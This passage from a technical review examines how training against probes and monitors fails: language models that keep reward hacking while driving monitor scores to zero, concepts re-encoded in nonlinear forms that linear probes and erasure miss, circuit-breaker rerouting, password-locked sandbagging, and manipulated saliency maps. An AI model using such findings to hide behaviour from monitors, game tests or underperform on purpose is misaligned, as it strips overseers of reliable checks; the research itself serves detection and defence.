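In another experiment, Fel and colleagues tried to reduce harmful answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and from a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to stop refusing. They compared an earlier method, which sends gradients through a regularly refitted probe, with a reward from a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the original model. The harm score runs from 0 to 1. For each method, the table gives the checkpoint with the lowest harm score among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness and answered at least 80% of safe prompts.

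| Model | Training | Harm score | Original probe's AUROC | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Mistral | Gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Mistral | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Llama | Gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 0.52 | 90% |
| Llama | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.85 | 86% |

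The two methods differ in more than their gradients, so the table doesn't isolate the cause. Two further comparisons come closer to isolating it. Using the earlier method's probe as a reward, without gradients through its score, kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86. Adding a penalty on the model's own activations to another training objective lowered that AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral (to 0.67) and by 0.10 on Llama (to 0.74). Each setting had only one run, but the result agrees with the Countdown result, which Fel and colleagues averaged over three runs.

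The original probe can still detect a concept after it rotates. With the frozen copy, the difference of means on Mistral rotated by about 50°, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The formula Φ(d′·cos θ/√2), which describes a probe that reads only part of a rotated concept, predicts about 0.77. With gradients through the probe, the rotation reached 62°, for which the formula predicts 0.70, but the measured AUROC was no higher than 0.64. The probe's performance therefore depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size, and gradients through a probe push activations specifically along the direction it reads.

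Longer training made this worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly trained linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. A guarantee that applies only when the harm feature is above 0.5 would then be especially misleading, because safe answers would meet that condition more often than harmful ones.

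The frozen copy can't undergo this change, but training can still exploit its score by changing the text the model writes. After 400 to 1,000 updates, the models trained with the frozen copy still had harm scores of about 0.01, and the original probe still worked. But the models had begun producing long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, and they answered only 40% (Mistral) and 58% (Llama) of safe prompts.

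### Failed monitors and persistent behaviors

In Countdown, the original probe stopped working, but the model had also nearly stopped cheating. This is less alarming than a model that cheats undetected. Still, if later training brought the cheating back, the probe would miss much of it, because its balanced accuracy was 0.57. In BLOCK-EM, by contrast, the penalized features' activations stayed low on the training data while the unsafe behavior came back.

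*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) gives an example in which the same monitor reading accompanied very different behavior. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. The reward depended on one visible test, which the model could pass by writing the test's expected answer into the program. Hidden tests showed whether the program actually solved the problem.

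Two of their monitors estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since this kind of cheating needs little reasoning. Before training, both distinguished cheating from honest solutions moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Zhou and Tao then used each monitor to penalize early commitment while training three models that differed only in random seed.

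At the end of all six runs, the median monitor score was zero. The share of programs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was 16%, 88% and 94% in the three runs with the first monitor, and 9%, 13% and 93% in the three with the second. In the runs with high rates, the models had learned to get low monitor scores while still cheating. The average score was no more reliable than the median. With the second monitor, it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

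These monitors score the model's likely answers rather than directions in its activations, so the experiment isn't evidence of re-encoding. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that both can occur under the same settings. Zhou and Tao also trained three models against an activation probe, and all three cheated on more than 95% of problems. But the training code applied the probe at a different position in the text from the one where it had worked, and the probe's score was almost exactly zero from the first step. So those runs don't test how a working probe would have performed.

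## How a concept survives where linear probes cannot read it

When training moved a concept to a new direction in Fel and colleagues' language models, a newly trained linear probe could still read it. Developers could therefore keep finding and removing each new direction. But a network can represent a concept in a form that no linear probe can read, and removing directions often enough can cause training to produce that form.

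### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for removing everything that a linear probe could use to detect a concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE edits the activations so that their average is the same either way. Belrose and colleagues prove that equal averages are equivalent to "linear guardedness", which means that no linear probe can get a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual ones for training probes.

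One direction of the proof shows that if examples with and without the concept have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant score. Let the probe's score be w·h + b, where h is the activation. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that group's average score (Jensen's inequality). That average score depends only on the group's average activation, so it is the same value s for both groups. The probe's loss is therefore at least as high as if it had output s for every example.

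In symbols, LEACE replaces h with

h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the one direction that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. No other affine edit that equalizes the averages has a smaller mean squared effect on the activations. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear probes for the person's gender fell to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

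This guarantee comes from removing the direction along which the average activation changes with the concept, not the direction that a probe reads. When Fel and colleagues removed a least-squares probe's direction from a small network, a new linear probe still predicted all of the concept's variance (R² = 1.00).

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions had no effect. The model evidently relies heavily on linearly readable information. But its weights were fixed, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent could "circumvent" such erasure during training by encoding a concept nonlinearly.

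### What equal averages leave open

Suppose two coordinates of an activation, a and b, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the concept is present when their product is positive:

| a | b | a·b | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Present |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Absent |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Absent |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Present |

Knowing only a, or only b, leaves the concept at 50%. Knowing both determines it. The average activation is (0, 0) whether the concept is present or absent, so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear probe trained on these activations would learn to give every case the same score. But two ReLU units are enough to read the concept, because

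ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

The guarantee concerns a linear probe's loss rather than its accuracy. The linear rule "present if a + b > 1" gets three of the four rows right, even though the convex loss of its scores is no lower than that of a constant answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal average scores with and without the concept don't force AUROC to 0.5 either. For example, if a probe gives 0 to every case without the concept and −1, −1 and 2 to the three cases with it, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 1/3. The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to compute the erasure.

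Someone who already knows a can read the concept from b alone with a linear probe. He and colleagues show the same weakness in real data, using 19,237 chest X-rays labeled for a collapsed lung and for a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If a linear score is d higher for a collapsed lung and depends on nothing else, its average is 0.88d − 0.11d = 0.77d higher for images with a tube. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. If the score still separates the diagnoses by d, it must therefore be 0.77d lower for images with a tube than for other images with the same diagnosis, so someone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to detect the tube.

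After He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from image models, an attacker with only the resulting vectors was worse at detecting which patients had a tube than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the vectors still revealed who had a tube. A linear probe tested on all inputs together may therefore miss a concept that it could read within one kind of input.

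### Erasure in the middle of an image classifier

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of their classifier of land birds and water birds, with all of its weights still trainable. The original linear probe for the background then had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a newly trained one reached 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

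The average activations for land and water backgrounds were the same at layer 9, as LEACE requires, but the activations spread in different directions around that average. In the simplest such case, two coordinates rise and fall together for one background, while for the other, one rises as the other falls. The sign of their product identifies the background, as in the table. Two other linear erasure methods produced the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes.

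A guarantee that layer 9 of this network contains no linearly readable information about the background would be nearly true, and refitting a linear probe there would produce little evidence against it. But the later layers could still recover the background. They may well have used it, since the classifiers with erasure did worse on misleading backgrounds than those trained with penalties at the same layer.

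It is less clear whether training moved the background into this nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe trained before the LEACE erasure still worked afterwards, which suggests that the nonlinear information was already there and LEACE didn't remove it.

### How a ReLU layer multiplies two features

Let a be the strength of a feature that the network is supposed to use, let b be the strength of an unwanted concept, and let one unit compute ReLU(a + b). The concept's effect on the unit is half the difference between its outputs for b and −b:

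½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] = ½b + ½m,

where m has the sign of a·b and the size of whichever of a and b is smaller in absolute value.

When a = 3, the unit outputs 4 for b = 1 and 2 for b = −1, so the concept's effect at b = 1 is half the difference, or 1. When a = −3, the unit outputs 0 for both values of b, so the effect is 0. The average effect is ½, which is the term ½b. The term ½m adds ½ when a = 3 and subtracts ½ when a = −3.

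Linear erasure removes ½b from the layer because that part correlates with the concept. If a is symmetric around zero and independent of b, erasure leaves ½m in place, because ½m is positive as often as negative for any given b. Multiplying the sign of a by the sign of m still recovers the sign of b. This is the same pattern as in the table, with m as the second coordinate. Fel and colleagues use the term "product code" for storing a concept as a product with another feature.

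A whole layer contains many units with different weights, and their combined output is a smoother version of the same product. In the trained networks, a fit using only products of the concept and the core features, divided by the input's length, explained 92–94% of the code's variance.

This code can exist before training. In five networks with random weights, a linear probe could not predict the concept after erasure, but a nonlinear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. In the trained networks, the code was weak when erasure began, at 8–9% of the activation's typical size. When Fel and colleagues kept recomputing and removing the concept's direction, the code grew to 27–29%. Training therefore amplified a by-product of the ReLU layer, and the next layer learned to use it.

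### Why a later layer has to decode it

A linear readout can't benefit from the product code. As in the linear network of the previous section, let δ be the prediction error, x_u the unwanted concept and β its coefficient in the best linear prediction. Let c be the part of the activation that contains the code. If the network has already fitted the core features exactly, the average error for a given input just after erasure is −βx_u. With a squared loss, the gradient for the readout's weights on c is then

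E(δc) = −β·E(x_u·c) = 0.

The last step holds because erasure leaves nothing that correlates with x_u. Gradient descent therefore has no signal for changing those weights, and no values of the weights would make the readout's score correlate with the concept.

A later nonlinear layer can use the code, because it receives a as well as m and can combine their signs. Fel and colleagues tested this by removing the block after the erasure, which left only a linear readout. With a new erasure every ten steps, a nonlinear probe still predicted the concept with an R² of 0.93, but the network's task accuracy fell to chance (0.50) because each erasure also removed some of the core features.

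The lemma applies to a readout's scores but not necessarily to the decision made from them. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that choosing the highest of several linear scores can be nonlinear enough to reveal an erased concept. In its example, a four-class classifier predicts which quadrant of a plane a point lies in, and the quadrant determines the concept. Each row of the table is one quadrant. The paper finds that the predicted class can reveal little about the concept when there are only two classes.

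### How often the direction is refitted

The linear encoding grows faster than the product code. A new linear encoding lowers the error immediately, because the readout already uses the direction in which it grows. The product code lowers the error only if an earlier layer writes it strongly and a later layer can decode it. At first the code is weak and no layer has learned to decode it, so strengthening only the writing or only the decoding barely reduces the error.

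Fel and colleagues tested how this race depends on the refitting interval. Their network had one ReLU block before the erasure and one after, and it predicted a yes-or-no label from several core features and one unwanted feature. After training the network normally, they erased the unwanted feature and trained for another 6,000 steps, recomputing the direction to erase at regular intervals. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

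| Steps between refits | Linear probe's R² | Accuracy just after a new erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 0.50 |
| 10 or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

When the intervals between refits were long, the network rebuilt the linear encoding. A linear probe could then find it, and the next erasure removed it along with some of the core features, so accuracy fell below 0.652. When the intervals were short, the linear encoding had no time to become useful, but the product code survived every erasure and kept growing. In the end, the network used the unwanted feature about as well as before. A linear probe could barely detect the feature, but a nonlinear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.99.

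This result came from a very small network and a single random seed, and the limit between 10 and 20 steps is not constant. In a similar experiment with five seeds and a refit every 20 steps, the linear encoding dominated for the first few hundred steps, and then all five networks switched to the product code. After 600 to 800 steps, their accuracy just after a new erasure was within 0.01 of the best possible, and the linear probe's R² eventually fell to between 0.12 and 0.27. Longer training can therefore have the same effect as more frequent refitting.

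When the erasure was never refitted, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly within 100 steps, and the product code shrank. If developers who rely on linear erasure refit it rarely, the concept comes back in a form they can detect, but refitting more often may let it come back in a form that the same tools can't detect.

Fel and colleagues suggest checking behavior instead, by comparing the network's accuracy just after a new erasure with the best accuracy possible without the concept. They could calculate that best possible accuracy for the small network, but nobody knows it for a language model, so a high score after erasure could also mean that the model never needed the concept.

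### Signs of nonlinear encoding in larger models

The language models in Fel and colleagues' experiments showed little sign of a product code. In the harmfulness runs, nonlinear probes did slightly better than linear ones, but by about the same margin as in a model trained without any penalty for harm. This held even though one method refitted its probe after every update.

Their experiment on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. They trained OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, on about 125,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and penalized the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction that they refitted every ten steps. After 975 steps, the original direction's AUROC had fallen from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly.

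However, these runs used penalties or rewards, and linear erasure is a stricter constraint. Erasure blocks every linear encoding at the layer as long as the erased direction is up to date, whereas a penalty only discourages them. Training may therefore have put less pressure on the language models to encode the concept nonlinearly, and the results don't show what they would do under frequent erasure.

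The image classifier gives mixed evidence. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at its last layer and refitted it at every step, a nonlinear probe never beat a linear one by more than 0.004 AUROC. This fits the lemma, because the readout after that layer was linear. But they probed the activations before the erasure, where linear probes already scored above 0.96, so a nonlinear probe had little room to do better.

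### Erasing a concept for nonlinear readers too

No probe of any kind can read a concept if the activations are independent of it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving this independence without destroying other information is intractable in general, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it would probably be at least as hard as decrypting it.

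In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim to erase a concept from an activation x. They train an encoder that turns x into a new vector z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from z and the concept's value. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on statistical dependence between z and the concept. They prove that in the ideal case, where reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z contains everything in x except the concept.

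The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in x, and nothing guarantees that training meets the theorem's conditions. The method still did better than earlier ones. On BERT's vectors for biographies, it reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession prediction accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method kept profession accuracy at about 61%. Simai and colleagues worked with activations from frozen models, so their results don't show what happens when the model keeps training against the erasure.

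Even when an activation is fully independent of a concept, combining it with other information can still reveal the concept. He and colleagues illustrate this with two independent random bits, W and Z. If an activation contains only W XOR Z, it is independent of Z, and no probe on that activation can do better than guessing Z. But anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly. In a language model, a later layer might get W from another token's activation. So a proof that one activation is independent of a concept would not rule out that the model uses the concept later.

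## Representation rerouting as deliberate relocation

The re-encoding caused by a penalty on a feature was a side effect of training, but training can also move activations on purpose. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defense that does this on harmful text, using a training method called representation rerouting. The defense is named after electrical circuit breakers, which cut the power when something goes wrong, because the model is supposed to break down when it starts to write a harmful answer.

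### Two sets of text and two losses

The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. When a model refuses a harmful request, it doesn't produce the activations behind a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses harmful requests, so for this model Zou and colleagues included harmful answers in the circuit breaker set without the requests that led to them. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

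During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model that is changing. Let h be the frozen copy's activation at some token and layer, and h′ the changing model's activation at the same place. On the circuit breaker set, the loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖).

On the retain set, it is the distance between the two activations:

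L_retain = ‖h − h′‖.

Suppose a harmful sentence has the activation h = (4, 0) before training. If training moves the activation to h′ = (4, 3), the dot product is 16 and the lengths are 4 and 5, so the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8 and the rerouting loss is 0.8. If training then moves it to (0, 3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. ReLU keeps the loss at 0 for negative cosines too, so moving the activation past a right angle to h doesn't reduce the loss further.

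At step t of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + α(t/2T)·L_retain.

For Llama, α was 10, so the weight on the loss that moves harmful activations starts at 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through training, and ends at 5. The weight on the loss that keeps other activations in place rises from 0 to 2.5 to 5 over the same period. At the midpoint, a cosine of 0.8 in the first loss adds 6 to the total, and a cosine of 0 adds nothing.

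Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices in the layers up to 20. They trained for 150 steps with batches of 16, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They also tried giving the harmful activations a random target direction, but this was less stable, and some versions failed to converge on Llama.

### The results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested each model on plain harmful requests and under nine kinds of attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with and three measures of ordinary performance.

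| | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average with the nine attacks | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

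None of the six knowledge and reasoning scores fell by more than about two points. The main side effect was more refusals, with the rerouted Llama refusing 31 of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 11 before rerouting. The protection also depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on only one category of harm, the protection carried over mainly to similar categories.

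Researchers have since defeated circuit breakers with stronger attacks, so these figures from the first tests don't measure how safe such a model is today.

Harm could also be detected from the original models' activations. On five of the tests, Zou and colleagues left the models unchanged and used a probe to block any answer it flagged as harmful. This reduced average compliance on Mistral from 80.6% to 19.0% with a linear probe and 14.3% with a nonlinear one, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. The probes had an easier test, though, because none of the attacks targeted them.

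### Old readings on new activations

At the start of a harmful answer, the cosines between the original and rerouted Llama's activations changed greatly from layer 10 onward but little at layer 5. The activations often became much longer too, although neither loss requires this on harmful text. In one example with Mistral, the activations began to change only after the model had started writing. The cosines then fell slightly, while the lengths in later layers rose sharply.

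Tsatsos found that after distillation on about 800,000 samples, each prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's, and the old probes still worked. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore near the largest change in that study, whereas rerouting keeps changing the activations until the cosine reaches 0.

Even a cosine of 0 doesn't determine what happens to a particular labeled feature. Suppose h = (1, 1) and a feature's value is the first coordinate. Both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal to h, but the feature's value is 1 for the first, the same as for h, and −1 for the second. For each harmful activation, the condition h·h′ = 0 puts only one equation on the 4,096 numbers in h′, so a labeled feature can take any value unless its direction is parallel to h. Zou and colleagues compared whole activations rather than individual features, so their results don't show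 which features' values changed.

The growth in length makes this even less certain. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that training can lower a cosine by adding a large new component instead of removing the old one. If h = (4, 0) becomes (4, 40), the cosine between the two falls to about 0.1, but a probe on the first coordinate still reads 4. Llama rescales each activation to a standard size before passing it to the next layer, which therefore receives the old component at about a tenth of its former strength. The feature would then lose much of its effect on the output without any change in the probe's reading. Sondej and Yang replaced the cosine with a dot product, which doesn't fall when training adds a component at right angles to h. In their tests, this disrupted the model much less for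 the same amount of unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge).

Rerouting can also take harmful text outside a guarantee's scope. If h and h′ are orthogonal, then

‖h − h′‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖²,

so the new activation is at least as far from the old one as the old one is from zero. At least one of the 4,096 coordinates must therefore change by ‖h‖/√4096 or more, which is the root-mean-square size of the old coordinates. No box narrower than that in every coordinate can contain both activations.

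A proof about the layers after layer 20 would still be correct, because rerouting doesn't change their weights. Similarly, a Con_spec proof about the head stays correct when developers fine-tune only the encoder. Rechecking the labeled features on ordinary conversations probably wouldn't reveal that the proof no longer covered harmful text, because the retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

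A new probe might still detect harmful text. To reroute only harmful text, the model has to treat it differently from ordinary text, and Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could detect when rerouting happens. But the loss doesn't specify where the harmful activations should go. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, note that it doesn't push these activations away from the new activations for harmless text or group them together. Their defense adds a loss term for each of these goals. Without such terms, activations for different kinds of harmful text may end up in different directions, and a probe trained on some kinds may miss others.

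### Whether the capability is still there

A rerouted model could have lost the ability to produce the behavior in the circuit breaker set, or it could still have the ability but not use it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) investigated this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, using an ability that is easy to measure. They imitated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, by fine-tuning models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password.

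Their method, reference-grafting, tries to bring back the correct answers without the password. Let v be the unit direction from the average activation without the password to the average activation with it. Grafting replaces an activation h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v,

where t is the average reading along v when the password is present. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reading was −28 without the password and 68 with it. When Le and colleagues raised the reading gradually, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, at a reading of roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Removing the component along v sets the reading to 0, which is only 29% of the way and often wasn't enough. Across eleven models, grafting at up to five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the accuracy that the models had lost without the password.

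Le and colleagues then applied representation rerouting to the activations that the locked Qwen model produces without the password. Over four runs, the graft that had recovered 99% of the lost accuracy now recovered −11%, leaving accuracy below the locked level. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They also fitted a more flexible map from locked to unlocked activations. It matched the unlocked reading along the lock's direction almost exactly, with an error of 0.01, but recovered at most 2% of the lost accuracy. Their explanation is that the rerouting acts again each time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed edit made earlier. This is perhaps the most relevant result for feature guarantees, because a direction that had controlled the behavior no longer did so after rerouting, even when its reading was almost exactly right.

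The rerouted model still had the capability. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the ceiling, and removing the LoRA matrices that rerouting had added restored the ordinary password lock. Le and colleagues conclude that the capability was "gated, not destroyed". The accuracy with the password is better evidence for this than the effect of removing the matrices, because they measured it while the matrices were active. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing its matrices brings back the earlier model whatever effect the matrices had.

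Le and colleagues also tested a rerouted model from earlier work by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when measured only by which answer letter the model preferred. But when the model wrote freely, its text scored only 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1 when it had the password, and grafting recovered only 35% of the lost accuracy in coherent form. Rerouting seems to have damaged this model's writing more than its choice of answer, so a test based only on the answer letter would overstate the recovery.

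Research on unlearning also suggests that changing activations often leaves knowledge in place. Sondej and Yang used circuit breaking to remove hazardous facts from Llama-3.1-8B, and further training largely reversed the effect. They think such methods damage representations that many facts share, and that later training can repair this damage. In a small Llama model, for example, the update to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France had 84% as strong an effect on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained new decoders on the activations of models after several kinds of unlearning. The decoders could still recover the sensitive knowledge, and the paper found that the unlearning methods had mostly made the models' own output layers insensitive to it.

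However, a capability can survive in a model without the behavior continuing undetected by a monitor. Zou and colleagues designed rerouting to disrupt harmful output, and in their tests it usually did. Their training did not change the layers after layer 20, so those layers never learned to produce harmful answers from the new activations. In the password experiment, the model still answered correctly when prompts included the password, but the rerouting targeted activations from prompts without it. Neither experiment shows a model continuing a harmful behavior through rerouted activations.

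## Explanations that stay the same while the model differs

Representation rerouting changes both a model's activations and its behavior. Research on image classifiers instead examines changes to how a network appears to work that leave its outputs nearly the same.

### Saliency maps and visualizations changed on purpose

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. Many methods calculate it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the map depends partly on the network's output on images that never occur. Suppose two networks each take two inputs, and the second input is 0 in every real image. If one network computes x₁ and the other computes x₁ + 5x₂, they give the same output on all real images, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5). A gradient map would show the second input as irrelevant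 in the first network and as the more important input in the other.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three standard image networks to change their saliency maps while keeping most of their classifications the same. Accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, saliency method and intended change, the targeted maps changed as intended on more than half of 10,000 test images.

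Heo and colleagues tested one network to see whether fine-tuning had changed what it relied on, in which case the new maps would have been correct. They altered the pixels of each image in order of importance and measured how far the classifier's score fell. When they took the order from the original maps, the results for the original and fine-tuned networks were almost identical. The order from the new maps lowered the scores less than a random order did. The fine-tuned network was evidently still using the same parts of the image, and the new maps were wrong.

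Some explanations were harder to change. Swapping the maps for two objects in the same picture worked on about 95% of test pictures with one network and method, but on at most 4% with another network, DenseNet121. Changing the explanations from a method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points.

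Researchers also interpret a neuron or channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) changed which images most activated the channels in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. When they ranked a larger set of images by how strongly each channel responded, the old and new rankings had an average correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean no change. Many channels therefore kept much of their earlier behavior even though different images now activated them most.

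Nanfack and colleagues also checked for the "whack-a-mole problem", in which a channel's role moves to another channel. They compared each original channel with all the other channels in the changed network and found little sign of relocation, although they say their measures may be imperfect. One possible reason is that most images, ranked by how strongly they activated each channel, stayed in a similar order.

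In another test, the images that most strongly activated 200 neurons became more balanced by gender, but the network's bias hardly changed. Its largest gender gap, in how often it recognized baseball players, fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

A feature visualization is an artificial image that a program adjusts step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified networks so that these images were unrelated to the units' behavior on natural photographs. In one network, changing the visualizations of the whole last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units in a layer had almost the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

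Full access to a network may not be enough to detect such changes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with the weights and training data.

### From deliberate changes to ordinary training

All of these networks differ from the originals because someone set out to change the explanation. Heo and colleagues and Nanfack and colleagues rewarded that change during training, and Geirhos and colleagues built it into the networks. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward it. The results show that explanations can stop matching behavior when someone optimizes for that, but not how often this happens otherwise.

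Training with a penalty on a labeled feature is a closer parallel, because its objective also depends on something people use to interpret the model. But a model can also satisfy the penalty by removing the unwanted concept, as some of Fel and colleagues' bird classifiers did. Heo and colleagues and Nanfack and colleagues also trained their networks to keep their original classifications, so the networks could rarely remove the behavior behind an explanation. The success rates in those two studies are therefore probably a poor guide to how often a penalty causes a model to relocate a behavior.

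In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues took an ordinary trained network, without manipulating it, and generated a visualization for each class. They then compared the activations each visualization produced with those of real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to the visualization for "cat" as to photographs of unrelated classes. Their similarity to the visualization rose only in the last third. A visualization can therefore activate the right unit at the end while most of the network processes it differently from a real image. The mismatch was unintended, but the experiment compared two kinds of input to one network, so it doesn't show that further training makes the mismatch worse.

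### What must be known about a network first

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a visualization can show about a unit. They treat the unit as a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, and they assume a perfect visualization, which gives the inputs where f is largest and smallest and the values of f there. The theorem limits how well someone with this information can predict f(x) for a new input x.

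Always guessing the midpoint between f's largest and smallest values gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error if all that is known about f is that it is a neural network. For any f and any method, there is another network with the same visualization on which the method's worst error is at least half the range. Knowing that the network came from ordinary training doesn't help, and neither does predicting only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

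| What is known about the function | Can the visualization predict f(x)? | Can it show whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| A limit on how fast it can change | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its graph is flat (a plane), with two or more inputs | No | No |
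| Its graph is a straight line, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

It may seem surprising that the guarantee fails even for a plane. Take the functions

f = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and g = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂.

Both f and g have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so they have the same visualization. But at (1, 0), f is 0.99 and g is 0.01, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. This can't happen with only one input variable, because two points determine a straight line.

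A limit on how fast the function can change helps only near the two known points. If the output changes by at most 2 times the distance between inputs, then at a distance of 0.1 from the input where it reaches its maximum of 1, the output is at least 1 − 2·0.1 = 0.8. If it can change by 20 times the distance, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −1, which adds no information because the output is never below 0.

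SAE labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly have a similar weakness. A guarantee such as "if h1 ≥ 0.5, then h2 ≥ h1" also covers moderate values of h1, and those examples give little evidence about what moderate values mean. The theorem rules out only guarantees based on the extremes, so researchers can still use examples from across the whole range to test whether a value of 0.5 means "harmful request".

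### Features that change with a synonym

Explanations of a language model can also change when its weights stay fixed and only the wording of a text changes. Ladner and Althoff, whose certificates limit an SAE's reconstruction error, also measured how many of the SAE's 20 strongest features remain in the top 20 when the text is paraphrased. Like Galichin and colleagues, they measured overlap with the Jaccard index (features in both sets divided by features in either). With 20 features in each set, an index of 0.54 means the sets share 14.

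The table gives averages over all layers for the tested SAEs. The first column shows the results of replacing one word with a synonym, the second of replacing every content word before the measured position, and the third of having a language model rewrite the sentence.

| Model | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
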